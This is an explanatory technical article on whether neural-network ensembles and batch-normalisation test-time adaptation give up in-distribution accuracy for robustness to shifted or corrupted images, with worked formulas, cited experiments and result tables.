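# What robustness methods cost neural network ensembles in in-distribution accuracy

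## What do in-distribution accuracy and robustness mean for an ensemble?

A neural network ensemble combines the predictions of several networks trained on the same task. Practitioners use ensembles because they usually make fewer mistakes than a single member and tend to be more accurate when new data differ from the training data. Researchers have also developed many ways to make networks, alone or in ensembles, more accurate on noisy, blurred or foggy images, but some of these methods lower accuracy on ordinary images.

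*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports a trade-off in a single image classifier trained on clean pictures. The classifier was adapted with batch-normalisation (BN) adaptation, which re-estimates some of the network's internal scaling from the test images. This raised accuracy by 36.65 points, from 27.08% to 63.73%, on pictures with heavy impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour). It lowered accuracy by 0.79 points on slightly brightened pictures, which the classifier already handled well.

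Suppose a method gains G points of accuracy on a share q of the images in use and loses L points on the rest. It then raises average accuracy only if q is greater than L / (G + L). With the two figures above, that happens once about 2% of the images are that noisy. With a gain of 5 points and a loss of 4, the threshold is 44%. This formula weights all mistakes equally, which a hospital or a carmaker may not accept. It also requires a value for L, which can't be measured on a benchmark made only of corrupted images.

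### Accuracy and robustness

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers can't compute it exactly without the whole distribution, so they estimate it from the error on a test set drawn from that distribution (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way. Researchers can detect smaller differences between two methods by testing both on the same images, because only the images on which the methods disagree can affect the difference in accuracy.

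Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct on data from a changed distribution. "Robustness" is a looser term. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use it to mean keeping good accuracy and calibration under a shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change an attacker could make to an image.

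A high OOD score may mean only that a model is a better classifier everywhere. Effective robustness corrects for this by counting only the OOD accuracy beyond what the model's ID accuracy predicts. For a newly collected ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

ResNet-152, a widely used image network, scored 78.3% on the original images, so the line predicts 66.7% on the new ones. It scored 67.0%, which means it has almost no effective robustness. A method that lowered ID accuracy by 4 points and left OOD accuracy unchanged would gain more than 4 points of effective robustness on this line, even though no user would be better off. Effective robustness is therefore informative only when reported with both accuracies.

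### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution p(x) of input images x changes, while p(y|x), the relation between an image and its label y, stays the same. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of chairs and bikes and then applied to paintings of them, where a chair should still be labeled a chair. Image corruptions are also covariate shift, since fog in front of a truck does not change what the label should be.

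Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During an outbreak, a hospital may see far more X-rays of pneumonia, though these look the same as pneumonia X-rays did before. A classifier trained when pneumonia was rare will then underdiagnose it.

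A shift can also make a learned shortcut fail. Researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to train networks to tell blond hair from other hair. It contains very few blond men, so models typically learn to use "man" as a sign of "not blond" (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025). Gender is a spurious feature here because it goes with the label in the training data without determining it. The shortcut fails on test data with many blond men. In a more extreme example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while the test set has all shapes in all colours.

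These categories overlap. The hair in a CelebA portrait remains visible, so a shift can change the link between the label and gender, the feature the network relies on, without changing p(y|x) for the whole image. This difference matters when choosing a remedy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that if a covariate shift alters only the means and variances of a network's internal activations, normalising those activations again removes the shift. There is no reason to expect this to stop a network from relying on gender.

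### How a deep ensemble makes a prediction

The standard recipe for a deep ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains M copies of one network design separately on the full training set. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order. Bagging, an older technique, trains each member on a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. They recommended M = 5 as a default.

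To classify an image, each member produces a probability for every class, and the ensemble takes the plain average:

p(y|x) = (1/M) × [p₁(y|x) + … + p_M(y|x)].

If three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ensemble averages them to 0.6. The result can differ from a majority vote. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, two of the three members predict "dog", but the average is 0.62 and the ensemble predicts "cat". Confident members affect the average more, so anything that changes the members' confidence can change the ensemble's accuracy.

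### Batch normalisation in training and in use

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. Such a layer handles each channel of activations separately (a channel is the output of one learned filter across the image). It subtracts a mean μ, divides by the square root of a variance σ², and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

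x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),  y = γx̂ + β.

Here x is an activation, not a whole image, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current mini-batch, the small group of images that the network processes together. In ordinary prediction, it uses fixed values estimated over the training data, called the training statistics, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to depend on that image alone. BN adaptation replaces the training statistics with the mean and variance of the test batch, or blends the two, so the prediction for one image depends in part on the other images in the batch.

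Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and fog reduces both to 0.5. Normalising with the training statistics then gives activations with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, but the later layers learned to work with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Normalising with the foggy batch's own statistics restores the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If nothing has shifted, the training statistics are already right, and the batch gives only a noisier estimate of them. Each ensemble member has its own training statistics, so the replacement happens separately in every BN layer of every member.

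### The test sets

Most of the measurements use two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as the test set. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten classes, with 10,000 images in its test set. A network's ID accuracy is its accuracy on the test images from the collection it was trained on.

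ImageNet-V2 is harder to classify as in-distribution or shifted. Recht and colleagues built this set of 10,000 new images by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, from a similar period and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the originals, and a similar exercise for CIFAR-10 produced drops of 3 to 15 points. Overfitting to the old test set was an unlikely cause, because the models kept nearly the same ranking. The new images were slightly harder, and the team could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates.

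Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced much of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 to statistical bias in how the replication matched the difficulty of the images. After correction, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Researchers still classify ImageNet-V2 differently. Abe and colleagues treat it as OOD, while Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, describe it as drawn from the same distribution as ImageNet. "Close to in-distribution" seems the fairest label. A loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 strongly suggests a loss on ordinary images, but the original validation set measures that loss directly.

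The corruption benchmarks involve no such doubt, since a computer program makes the shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images and called the result ImageNet-C; CIFAR-10-C does the same to the CIFAR-10 test images. The types are:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
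- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Most of the corruptions have everyday causes, such as poor light, a moving camera or ice on the lens. The 15 types and five severities make 75 conditions. Four more types are meant for development, which is why Nado and colleagues report on 19 types and 95 conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, since the aim is to test performance on unfamiliar ones. Every corrupted picture has a clean version, so measuring the loss of ID accuracy takes just one more run. The usual summary score, mean corruption error (mCE), excludes results on the clean versions.

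The mildest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are barely a distribution shift. Guha Majumdar and Saha found BN adaptation harmful in 7 of the benchmark's 75 conditions (9.3%), mostly light changes of brightness, fog or contrast on which the source model (the network before adaptation) already scored about 90% or more. The average gain over all 75 conditions was 12.17 points. They tested only one network on one benchmark, so the harm rate may not hold for other models.

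### Measuring confidence as well as correctness

A classifier also attaches a probability to its answer. It is well calibrated if, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE), as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use it, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

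ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

For example, a classifier might label 100 images as cat or dog. It labels 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. It labels the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.6. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap by its share of the images, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Overall accuracy is 72%.

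The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the other. A correct answer at confidence 0.9 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and a wrong one scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The average over the 100 images is 0.396. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide by the number of classes, which would make it 0.198, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

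ECE and the Brier score can rank classifiers differently. A classifier that gives both animals a probability of 0.5 for every picture, and is right half the time, has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.5, which is worse than 0.396. Nado and colleagues warn of this weakness in ECE and add that its value depends on the number of bins.

Abe and colleagues show that an ensemble that averages its members' predictions never has a worse Brier score than the mean score of its members, and that the improvement equals the variance among their predictions. For the three members above, if the animal is a cat, the individual scores are 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.44, and the ensemble scores 0.32. This guarantee does not extend to accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest predicted probability.

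### Three costs and three families of method

A robustness method can reduce accuracy, worsen calibration or require more computation, and any of these effects can occur without the others. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's raw outputs by one number before they become probabilities, changes calibration but not accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. BN adaptation can improve calibration while reducing accuracy. When Nado and colleagues applied it to a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2, ECE improved from 0.085 to 0.065, but accuracy fell from 62.02% to 58.32% and the Brier score got slightly worse.

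Computation should be measured separately. Five networks take roughly five times as much computation as one, both to train and to run. Recomputing BN statistics takes little computation but requires a batch of test images. Accuracy is the main measure of how much a robustness method hurts performance on ordinary data. Calibration also matters in choosing a method when someone will act on the predicted probabilities, and computation matters when a larger single network could do as well with the same amount.

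The methods act at different stages. Plain ensembling trains each network as usual and then averages their outputs. Test-time adaptation changes a trained network during use, based on unlabelled test images alone. BN adaptation is the simplest form. TENT, another method that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested, also adjusts the learned scales and shifts to make the network's predictions more confident. Robust training acts earlier, during training itself, for instance by adding distorted or adversarially altered images to the training data. Diversity-seeking training gives the members different data or a joint objective that pushes their predictions apart.

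Researchers often combine ensembling with robustness methods. The original deep-ensemble recipe included adversarial training as an optional step, and Nado and colleagues applied BN adaptation to ensembles of ten. A loss of accuracy in a combined system may come from any of its parts, and only a comparison that adds them one at a time can show which. Robustness methods don't always reduce accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on several kinds of blur slightly reduced performance, but they also report three methods and architectures that improved corruption robustness without losing accuracy.

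## Does a plain deep ensemble give up accuracy for its robustness?

A plain deep ensemble is usually more accurate than a single model on both ordinary and shifted images. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) compared a single image classifier with an ensemble of three. The ensemble raised accuracy from 80.67% to 82.19% on ordinary ImageNet images and from 53.47% to 57.12% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The guarantee that averaging gives for the Brier score doesn't extend to accuracy, so the evidence that ensembles keep their in-distribution accuracy comes from experiments.

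### What averaging guarantees

The guarantee covers any score that is a convex function of the predicted probabilities. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the value of such a function at an average is no greater than the average of its values. The Brier score and the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability that a classifier gives to the true class, are both convex, so the guarantee holds for both, as Abe and colleagues point out.

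A line of algebra shows why the gain in Brier score equals the variance. Take one class, and let t be 1 if it is the true class and 0 if it isn't. If member i gives this class the probability pᵢ, and the members' mean is p̄, then

average of (pᵢ − t)² = (p̄ − t)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The left side is the members' average score for that class. The first term on the right is the ensemble's score, and the second is the variance of the members' predictions. Adding up the classes gives

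ensemble Brier score = average member Brier score − variance.

Abe and colleagues derive this correctly in an appendix, but the equation in their main text has a sign error, which would imply that disagreement between members is harmful.

The algebra doesn't depend on where an image came from, so the guarantee applies to clean photographs as much as to foggy ones. But it compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best. An ensemble of four good networks and one terrible one could be worse than each of the four good ones. This is a small worry for deep ensembles, whose members share a design and training recipe and tend to be about equally good.

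Averaging can lower accuracy even when it improves both the Brier score and the log loss. Suppose there are two classes, and three members give an image's true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two members classify the image correctly, but the third is so much more confident in the wrong class that the mean falls to 0.40 and the ensemble gets the image wrong. The members' Brier scores are 0.405, 0.405 and 1.62, which average 0.81, while the ensemble scores 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the members' predictions, 0.045 for each of the two classes. The log loss also improves, from an average of 1.17 to 0.92.

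*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) shows that if the loss is convex, an ensemble's expected loss never rises as members are added. The effect on accuracy varies by image and depends on the limit that the averaged prediction approaches as the ensemble grows. If that limit gives the true class the highest probability, then beyond some size, adding members keeps making the ensemble more likely to classify the image correctly. If the limit favours a wrong class, adding members eventually keeps making a correct classification less likely. The proof for accuracy assumes that the members' predictions are independent draws from one distribution, and it also requires some technical conditions that Mattei and Garreau admit are not mild.

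They illustrated this by applying MC dropout to a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless skin growths. MC dropout runs one network many times with different random units switched off and averages the results. As they added runs, log loss fell steadily, but accuracy on the whole test set showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that the average would classify correctly with unlimited runs and fell on the others.

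Whether an ensemble gains accuracy therefore depends on the mix of images. In a hypothetical test set, a very large ensemble is correct on 95% of images, and a typical member gets 98% of those right. The typical member also gets a quarter of the other 5% right, so it scores 94.35% overall. Compared with that member, the ensemble gains 1.9 points on the first group and loses 1.25 on the second. If the test set had more images of the second kind, the ensemble could score lower than a typical member.

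### ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

Abe and colleagues asked whether ensembles have any effective robustness, meaning out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what their in-distribution accuracy predicts. Intuitively, networks trained separately should agree on familiar images, where the training data constrain them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so averaging their predictions might give an ensemble robustness that no single network has.

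To test this, they collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks in 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks, each of a different design, from earlier research. They also used five copies each of ten CIFAR-10 designs and three ImageNet designs, where the copies of a design differed only in random seed. They combined four of the five copies to make homogeneous ensembles, whose members all have the same design. To make heterogeneous ensembles, they sorted the collected networks into groups by in-distribution accuracy and drew four at random from each group.

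They then plotted each model's error on ordinary test images against its error on shifted ones. The shifted sets included ImageNet-V2, the corruption benchmarks, CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set) and CINIC-10, which uses shrunken ImageNet pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Single networks fell close to a line, as other researchers had found, and the ensembles fell on the same line. One line fitted to both explained 99.5% of the variation in error on the shifted set for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and 85% for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. The team found no extra robustness in Brier score or log loss either, and mixing network designs within an ensemble didn't help.

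This result bears directly on whether ensembles pay for robustness. Along a line

OOD accuracy = a + b × ID accuracy,

with b positive, the two accuracies move together, and the OOD gain is b times the ID gain. The slope that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet-V2 was 1.11, so an ensemble that gains 1.5 points on the original images should gain about 1.7 on the new ones. A model that gave up ID accuracy and stayed on the line would lose OOD accuracy as well. To trade one for the other, it would have to leave the line. Plain ensembles move up the line, so the extra OOD accuracy comes with extra ID accuracy. This applies to members trained in the usual way, and not to members trained to disagree or altered by BN adaptation.

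As expected, members disagreed more on shifted images, but each member was also less certain there, and the team found that this uncertainty accounted for the extra disagreement. Among images on which members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same whether the images were ordinary or shifted. The gaps were mostly a few per cent or too small to distinguish from chance. Disagreement seems to reflect how hard an image is for this kind of network, and shifted sets contain more hard images.

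### A larger network instead of an ensemble

If ensembles are robust only because they are more accurate, a single network with the same accuracy should be equally robust. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, a network of similar depth with more channels in each layer. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 94.26% and the wide network 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, a shifted test set, they scored 86.10% and 86.26%. Both differences are within the variation between training runs.

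The two approaches tended to help with the same images. For each test image, the team measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. A statistical test could not distinguish this similarity from the similarity between two ensembles, or two single networks, of matching performance.

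They also compared the wide network with an ensemble of VGG-11s, an older design. The wide network scored 0.88 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 points higher on CINIC-10, which again fits the idea that the better classifier on ordinary images is also better on shifted ones.

These comparisons match models on accuracy, not computation, so they don't show which option needs less computation. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network on both kinds of data, and they note that training a single model to the same level is "not always straightforward". Someone with a good training recipe can build an ensemble by running it five times, without redesigning anything.

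### How firm is the result?

The best argument against this conclusion is that ensembles often gain more on shifted data than on ordinary data. The ensemble of Gabetni and colleagues gained 1.52 points on ImageNet and 3.65 on ImageNet-C, more than twice as much. The larger gain may reflect extra robustness, but a steep line relating clean to shifted accuracy could also produce it, since a network that already classifies four-fifths of the clean images correctly has less room to improve on them. Deciding between these explanations would require single networks trained the same way that reach about 82% on clean images, and the comparison doesn't include any. The difference between the two gains is smaller on CIFAR-10. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), a deep ensemble improved on a single ResNet-18 by 1.1 points on clean images (94.1% to 95.2%) and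 by 1.7 on the most severe corruptions (55.8% to 57.5%).

The line also fits less closely than the ImageNet-V2 result suggests. On CINIC-10 it leaves about 15% of the variation unexplained. Abe and colleagues fitted a coefficient there of 0.029 for single networks, with a standard error of 0.006, and 0.039 for ensembles, so the data don't rule out a modest difference between them. The published statistics for CIFAR-10.1 are identical to those for CINIC-10, presumably by mistake, and add no independent support. Under the strongest corruptions, single networks deviate from the line, although they still overlap heavily with ensembles. On one metric, expected calibration error, ensembles did show some effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1.

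So plain ensembles may have a little effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on shifted data than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. No study in this dispute reports that a full ensemble lost in-distribution accuracy. In the recent experiments on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the full ensemble was always more accurate than the single network on clean images.

A more serious gap is that nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles on WILDS, a collection of image and text datasets with shifts that arose in real applications. Ensembling generally improved accuracy and calibration by a clear margin, but it could fail when the team fine-tuned large language models. In that setting, a method that learns a distribution over the last layer's weights was much more accurate. One possible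 cause is that fine-tuned members usually start from the same pretrained weights, so their predictions may be too similar for averaging to help. The failure isn't universal. Gabetni and colleagues trained three classifiers on a shared BERT language model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and averaging them raised accuracy from 92.55% to 93%.

### Ensembles that share weights

Full ensembles take a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to get the same benefit from members that share weights. These efficient ensembles tend to lose some or all of the in-distribution accuracy gain.

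BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix W for each layer and gives member i two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ rᵢsᵢᵀ,

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. In effect, each member turns the layer's inputs and outputs up or down but can't change the pattern of connections any further. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need 1,048,576 weights. BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, only 1.6% more than a single network.

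Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.8%, compared with 94.1% for one ResNet-18 and 95.2% for the deep ensemble. On the most severe corruptions, its accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 55.8% for the single network and 57.5% for the deep ensemble. The differences between BatchEnsemble and the single network are within the margins of error. This is probably because BatchEnsemble's members hardly differ. On a measure of disagreement that is zero when all members predict the same probabilities, BatchEnsemble scored 0.002 on clean images and the deep ensemble scored 0.037. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members had almost identical weights and almost never disagreed.

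The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results, which Zamyatin and colleagues attribute largely to scale. The original experiments used wider networks and 250 to 375 passes through the training data, compared with 75 here. Larger networks might let the members differ more, but Gabetni and colleagues got a similar result for BatchEnsemble on ImageNet with a much bigger network.

Their comparison covers several efficient designs. Packed Ensembles split a network into narrower members that run side by side. MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output) trains one network with several inputs and outputs to make several predictions in one pass. The team's own method, Hydra Ensembles, starts from a trained vision transformer, a network that relates the parts of an image to one another through units called attention heads. It makes three copies, removes about a third of the heads from each and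 fine-tunes the copies separately. It then merges them by averaging the weights of the layers between the heads, while each member keeps its own heads. The "Taylor" version removes the heads with the least estimated effect on the training loss. The "circuit" version tests heads one at a time and can also consider how well the network recognises unfamiliar images.

This table shows accuracies in per cent from Gabetni and colleagues. All the models are based on the same transformer design.

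| Model | ImageNet (clean) | ImageNet-C (average) | ImageNet-C (severity 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 | 53.47 | 31.97 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.19 | 57.12 | 35.97 |
| Hydra (Taylor) | 81.20 | 56.50 | 36.79 |
| Hydra (circuit) | 80.88 | 54.59 | 33.73 |
| MIMO | 80.59 | 55.42 | 34.40 |
| BatchEnsemble | 80.53 | 53.13 | 31.72 |
| MC dropout | 80.30 | 54.21 | 33.22 |
| Packed Ensembles | 79.23 | 50.23 | 28.81 |
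| One pruned network (Taylor) | 80.68 | 55.00 | 34.92 |

Every efficient ensemble is 1 to 3 points less accurate on clean images than the full ensemble. Packed Ensembles are worse than a single network on both clean and corrupted images, probably because each member is too narrow. MIMO and MC dropout are slightly less accurate than the single network on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, a trade-off that plain ensembles avoid. Their losses on clean images are tiny, however. MIMO's loss of 0.08 points is 40 images out of 50,000, and the team doesn't report how much these baselines vary between training runs.

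The loss for MC dropout is a little more believable because Zamyatin and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Of their four methods, dropout had the lowest accuracy on clean images (93.6%) and the highest under severe corruption (57.8%). They write that deep ensembles were the most accurate on every benchmark. Their own figures for corrupted images contradict this, though dropout's 0.3-point lead is within the margin of error.

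Hydra comes closest to the full ensemble while running much faster. It takes about 1.07 times as long as a single network, compared with almost three times for the ensemble. The Taylor version keeps about a third of the ensemble's gain on clean images and more than four-fifths of its gain on ImageNet-C. It beats the ensemble at the two highest corruption severities, despite being a point less accurate on clean images.

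A single pruned network already gains 1.53 points on ImageNet-C (last row of the table), about half of Hydra's total, so Hydra's result doesn't necessarily mean that its members complement one another especially well under heavy corruption. All the pruned networks had extra fine-tuning on randomly altered images, which may have made them more robust. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pruning from that of the fine-tuning.

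*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) explicitly allows for some loss of ID accuracy in its design. The method builds an ensemble from one finished network. For each member, it adds random changes to the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares so that its outputs on a sample of training images stay close to the original ones. The members therefore give similar outputs on familiar data but can differ elsewhere. For ImageNet, Quint allowed accuracy to fall by up to 0.50 points when choosing the settings. Accuracy on the final test fell from 81.07% to 80.83%, while expected calibration error improved from 0.091 to 0.054. Some of that improvement may come from temperature scaling, which Quint also applied to the ensemble.

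On CIFAR-10, the method reached 95.59% accuracy, compared with 95.74% for another uncertainty method applied to the same trained networks and 96.56% for a deep ensemble of five. Its members reproduce one network's answers on familiar images, so they can correct few of each other's mistakes, and averaging them adds little accuracy. They were better than the deep ensemble at flagging images from outside the CIFAR-10 classes, but Quint did not measure how accurately they classify corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

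## Why can batch-normalisation adaptation lower accuracy when nothing has shifted?

On unshifted images, batch-normalisation (BN) adaptation replaces training statistics that are still valid with a noisier estimate from the test batch. The loss can range from a fraction of a percentage point to nearly all of the network's accuracy, depending mainly on the batch's size and the classes in it.

### What adaptation changes

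Adaptation takes one pass through the network. Each BN layer in turn computes the mean and variance of each channel's activations, over all positions in all the images in the batch, and normalises with these instead of the stored values. Later BN layers therefore compute their statistics from activations that earlier ones have already renormalised. The filters, the final classifier and each channel's learned scale and shift do not change. In a ResNet-50, adaptation replaces about 53,000 stored means and variances and none of the 25.6 million trained weights.

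In one case the repair is exact. Suppose a corruption turns each activation a in a channel into sa + t, with the same positive s and the same t for every image. The channel's mean then moves from μ to sμ + t and its standard deviation from σ to sσ, so normalising with the new statistics gives

[sa + t − (sμ + t)] / sσ = (a − μ) / σ.

The right-hand side is what the later layers would have received from clean images. Real corruptions also destroy detail, which no choice of mean and variance can restore.

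Batch-normalisation adaptation works only if a corruption changes the batch statistics more than the choice of images does. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) checked this in one randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50. Different batches of clean images had very similar statistics, and so did different batches of noisy ones. Clean and noisy batches differed more, even when they contained the same pictures. Using statistics from only 32 images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%.

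Benz and colleagues concluded that BN statistics reflect a batch's style and not its content. But their comparison used random batches, which all contain a similar mix of classes, so it couldn't show the effect of an unusual mix.

### Gains on corrupted images but not on clean ones

Schneider and colleagues ran the broadest early test. They adapted a ResNet-50 separately to each corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, replacing the training statistics with statistics from all 50,000 images. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Blending the training statistics with those from batches of only eight images gave 48.6%. All 25 pretrained networks they took from a standard library also improved, as did networks trained for robustness. The best robustness-trained ResNet-50 rose from 58.1% to 64.5%.

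On clean ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, adaptation did not improve accuracy at any batch size. Accuracy only approached the source model's as the batches grew. This is expected if the batch statistics are a noisy estimate of training statistics that were already correct. The 3.7-point loss that Nado and colleagues measured on ImageNet-V2 may therefore depend partly on their batch size.

Adaptation can also fail on images that look badly corrupted. Schneider and colleagues measured this with mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. Adaptation improved a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7, but barely changed the same design when it was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 to 51.6). It made a larger version with the same pre-training worse (45.7 to 47.3), and a ResNet-152 first trained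 on unlabelled images slightly worse (63.7 to 64.2).

The team suggests that very large training sets can remove the difference in mean and variance between clean and corrupted images, leaving adaptation nothing to correct. Whether the data have shifted, for the purposes of BN adaptation, therefore depends on the network as well as the images. The team's suggestion would explain why the gain disappeared, but not why the largest network got worse.

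### Sampling error in small batches

A natural precaution is to blend the two sets of statistics. For a batch of n images, Schneider and colleagues use

μ̄ = [N / (N + n)] μₛ + [n / (N + n)] μₜ,

where μₛ is the training mean and μₜ the mean of the test batch. The same weights apply to the variances. N is a pseudo-sample size: the training statistics count as much as N extra images would. Setting N = 0 ignores the training statistics, and a very large N ignores the batch. With n = 8 and N = 16, two-thirds of the blend comes from training.

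To study the choice of N, the team modelled one channel with normally distributed activations. They measured the error in its statistics by the squared Wasserstein distance, which for two normal distributions is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. It is zero when the layer normalises with exactly the right values. On average, the distance between the blended statistics and the true ones is at least

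L = (σₜ − √[(Nσₛ² + (n − 1)σₜ²) / (N + n)])² + N²(μₜ − μₛ)² / (N + n)² + nσₜ² / (N + n)².

In this formula, μₜ and σₜ are the true test mean and standard deviation, not estimates from the batch. The first term comes from the error in the standard deviation. The second is the part of the mean shift that blending leaves uncorrected, and the third is sampling error in the mean.

Take a batch of eight and set both variances to 1. Without any shift, N = 0 gives

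L = (1 − √(7/8))² + 8/64 = 0.004 + 0.125 = 0.129.

With N = 16, the same calculation gives (1 − √(23/24))² + 8/576 = 0.014. If the mean has moved by one standard deviation, the second term adds nothing at N = 0 but (16/24)² = 0.444 at N = 16.

| Lower bound L for a batch of eight | N = 0 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.129 | 0.014 |
| Mean shifted by one standard deviation | 0.129 | 0.459 |

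Blending removes about nine-tenths of the error when nothing has shifted, but more than triples it under the shift. The setting that protects in-distribution accuracy therefore also weakens adaptation. In this example, the two settings are equally good when the mean has moved by about half a standard deviation. Anyone who chooses N in advance has to guess whether the test images will shift by more or less than that.

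The choice of N matters less with larger batches. With batches of 64 images, L is only 0.016 at N = 0 without a shift, and 0.050 at N = 16 under the shift.

The model simplifies by treating each image as one independent value, whereas a BN layer averages over many positions in each image. L is also only a lower bound. Under the same assumptions, the true average at N = 0 is 0.195, while L is 0.129. L measures distance, not accuracy, although Schneider and colleagues found that within each family of corruptions, error rates rose roughly in line with the distance between the clean and corrupted statistics.

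In their experiments, adaptation with N = 0 needed about eight images to beat the unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. With a single image, N = 16 lowered mCE from 76.7 to 71.4, while N = 1 raised it to 117.8. They recommend N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. But they tuned N on corrupted images, and a value that works best on those can still lower accuracy on clean ones.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how quickly unblended adaptation deteriorates as batches shrink. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 without adaptation got 82.0% of images wrong. Adaptation lowered this to 68.6% with batches of 64, but raised it to 83.1% with batches of four and to 99.2% with single images. With a single image, the layer sets every channel's average over that image to zero, which erases much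 of the information about which features the image contains.

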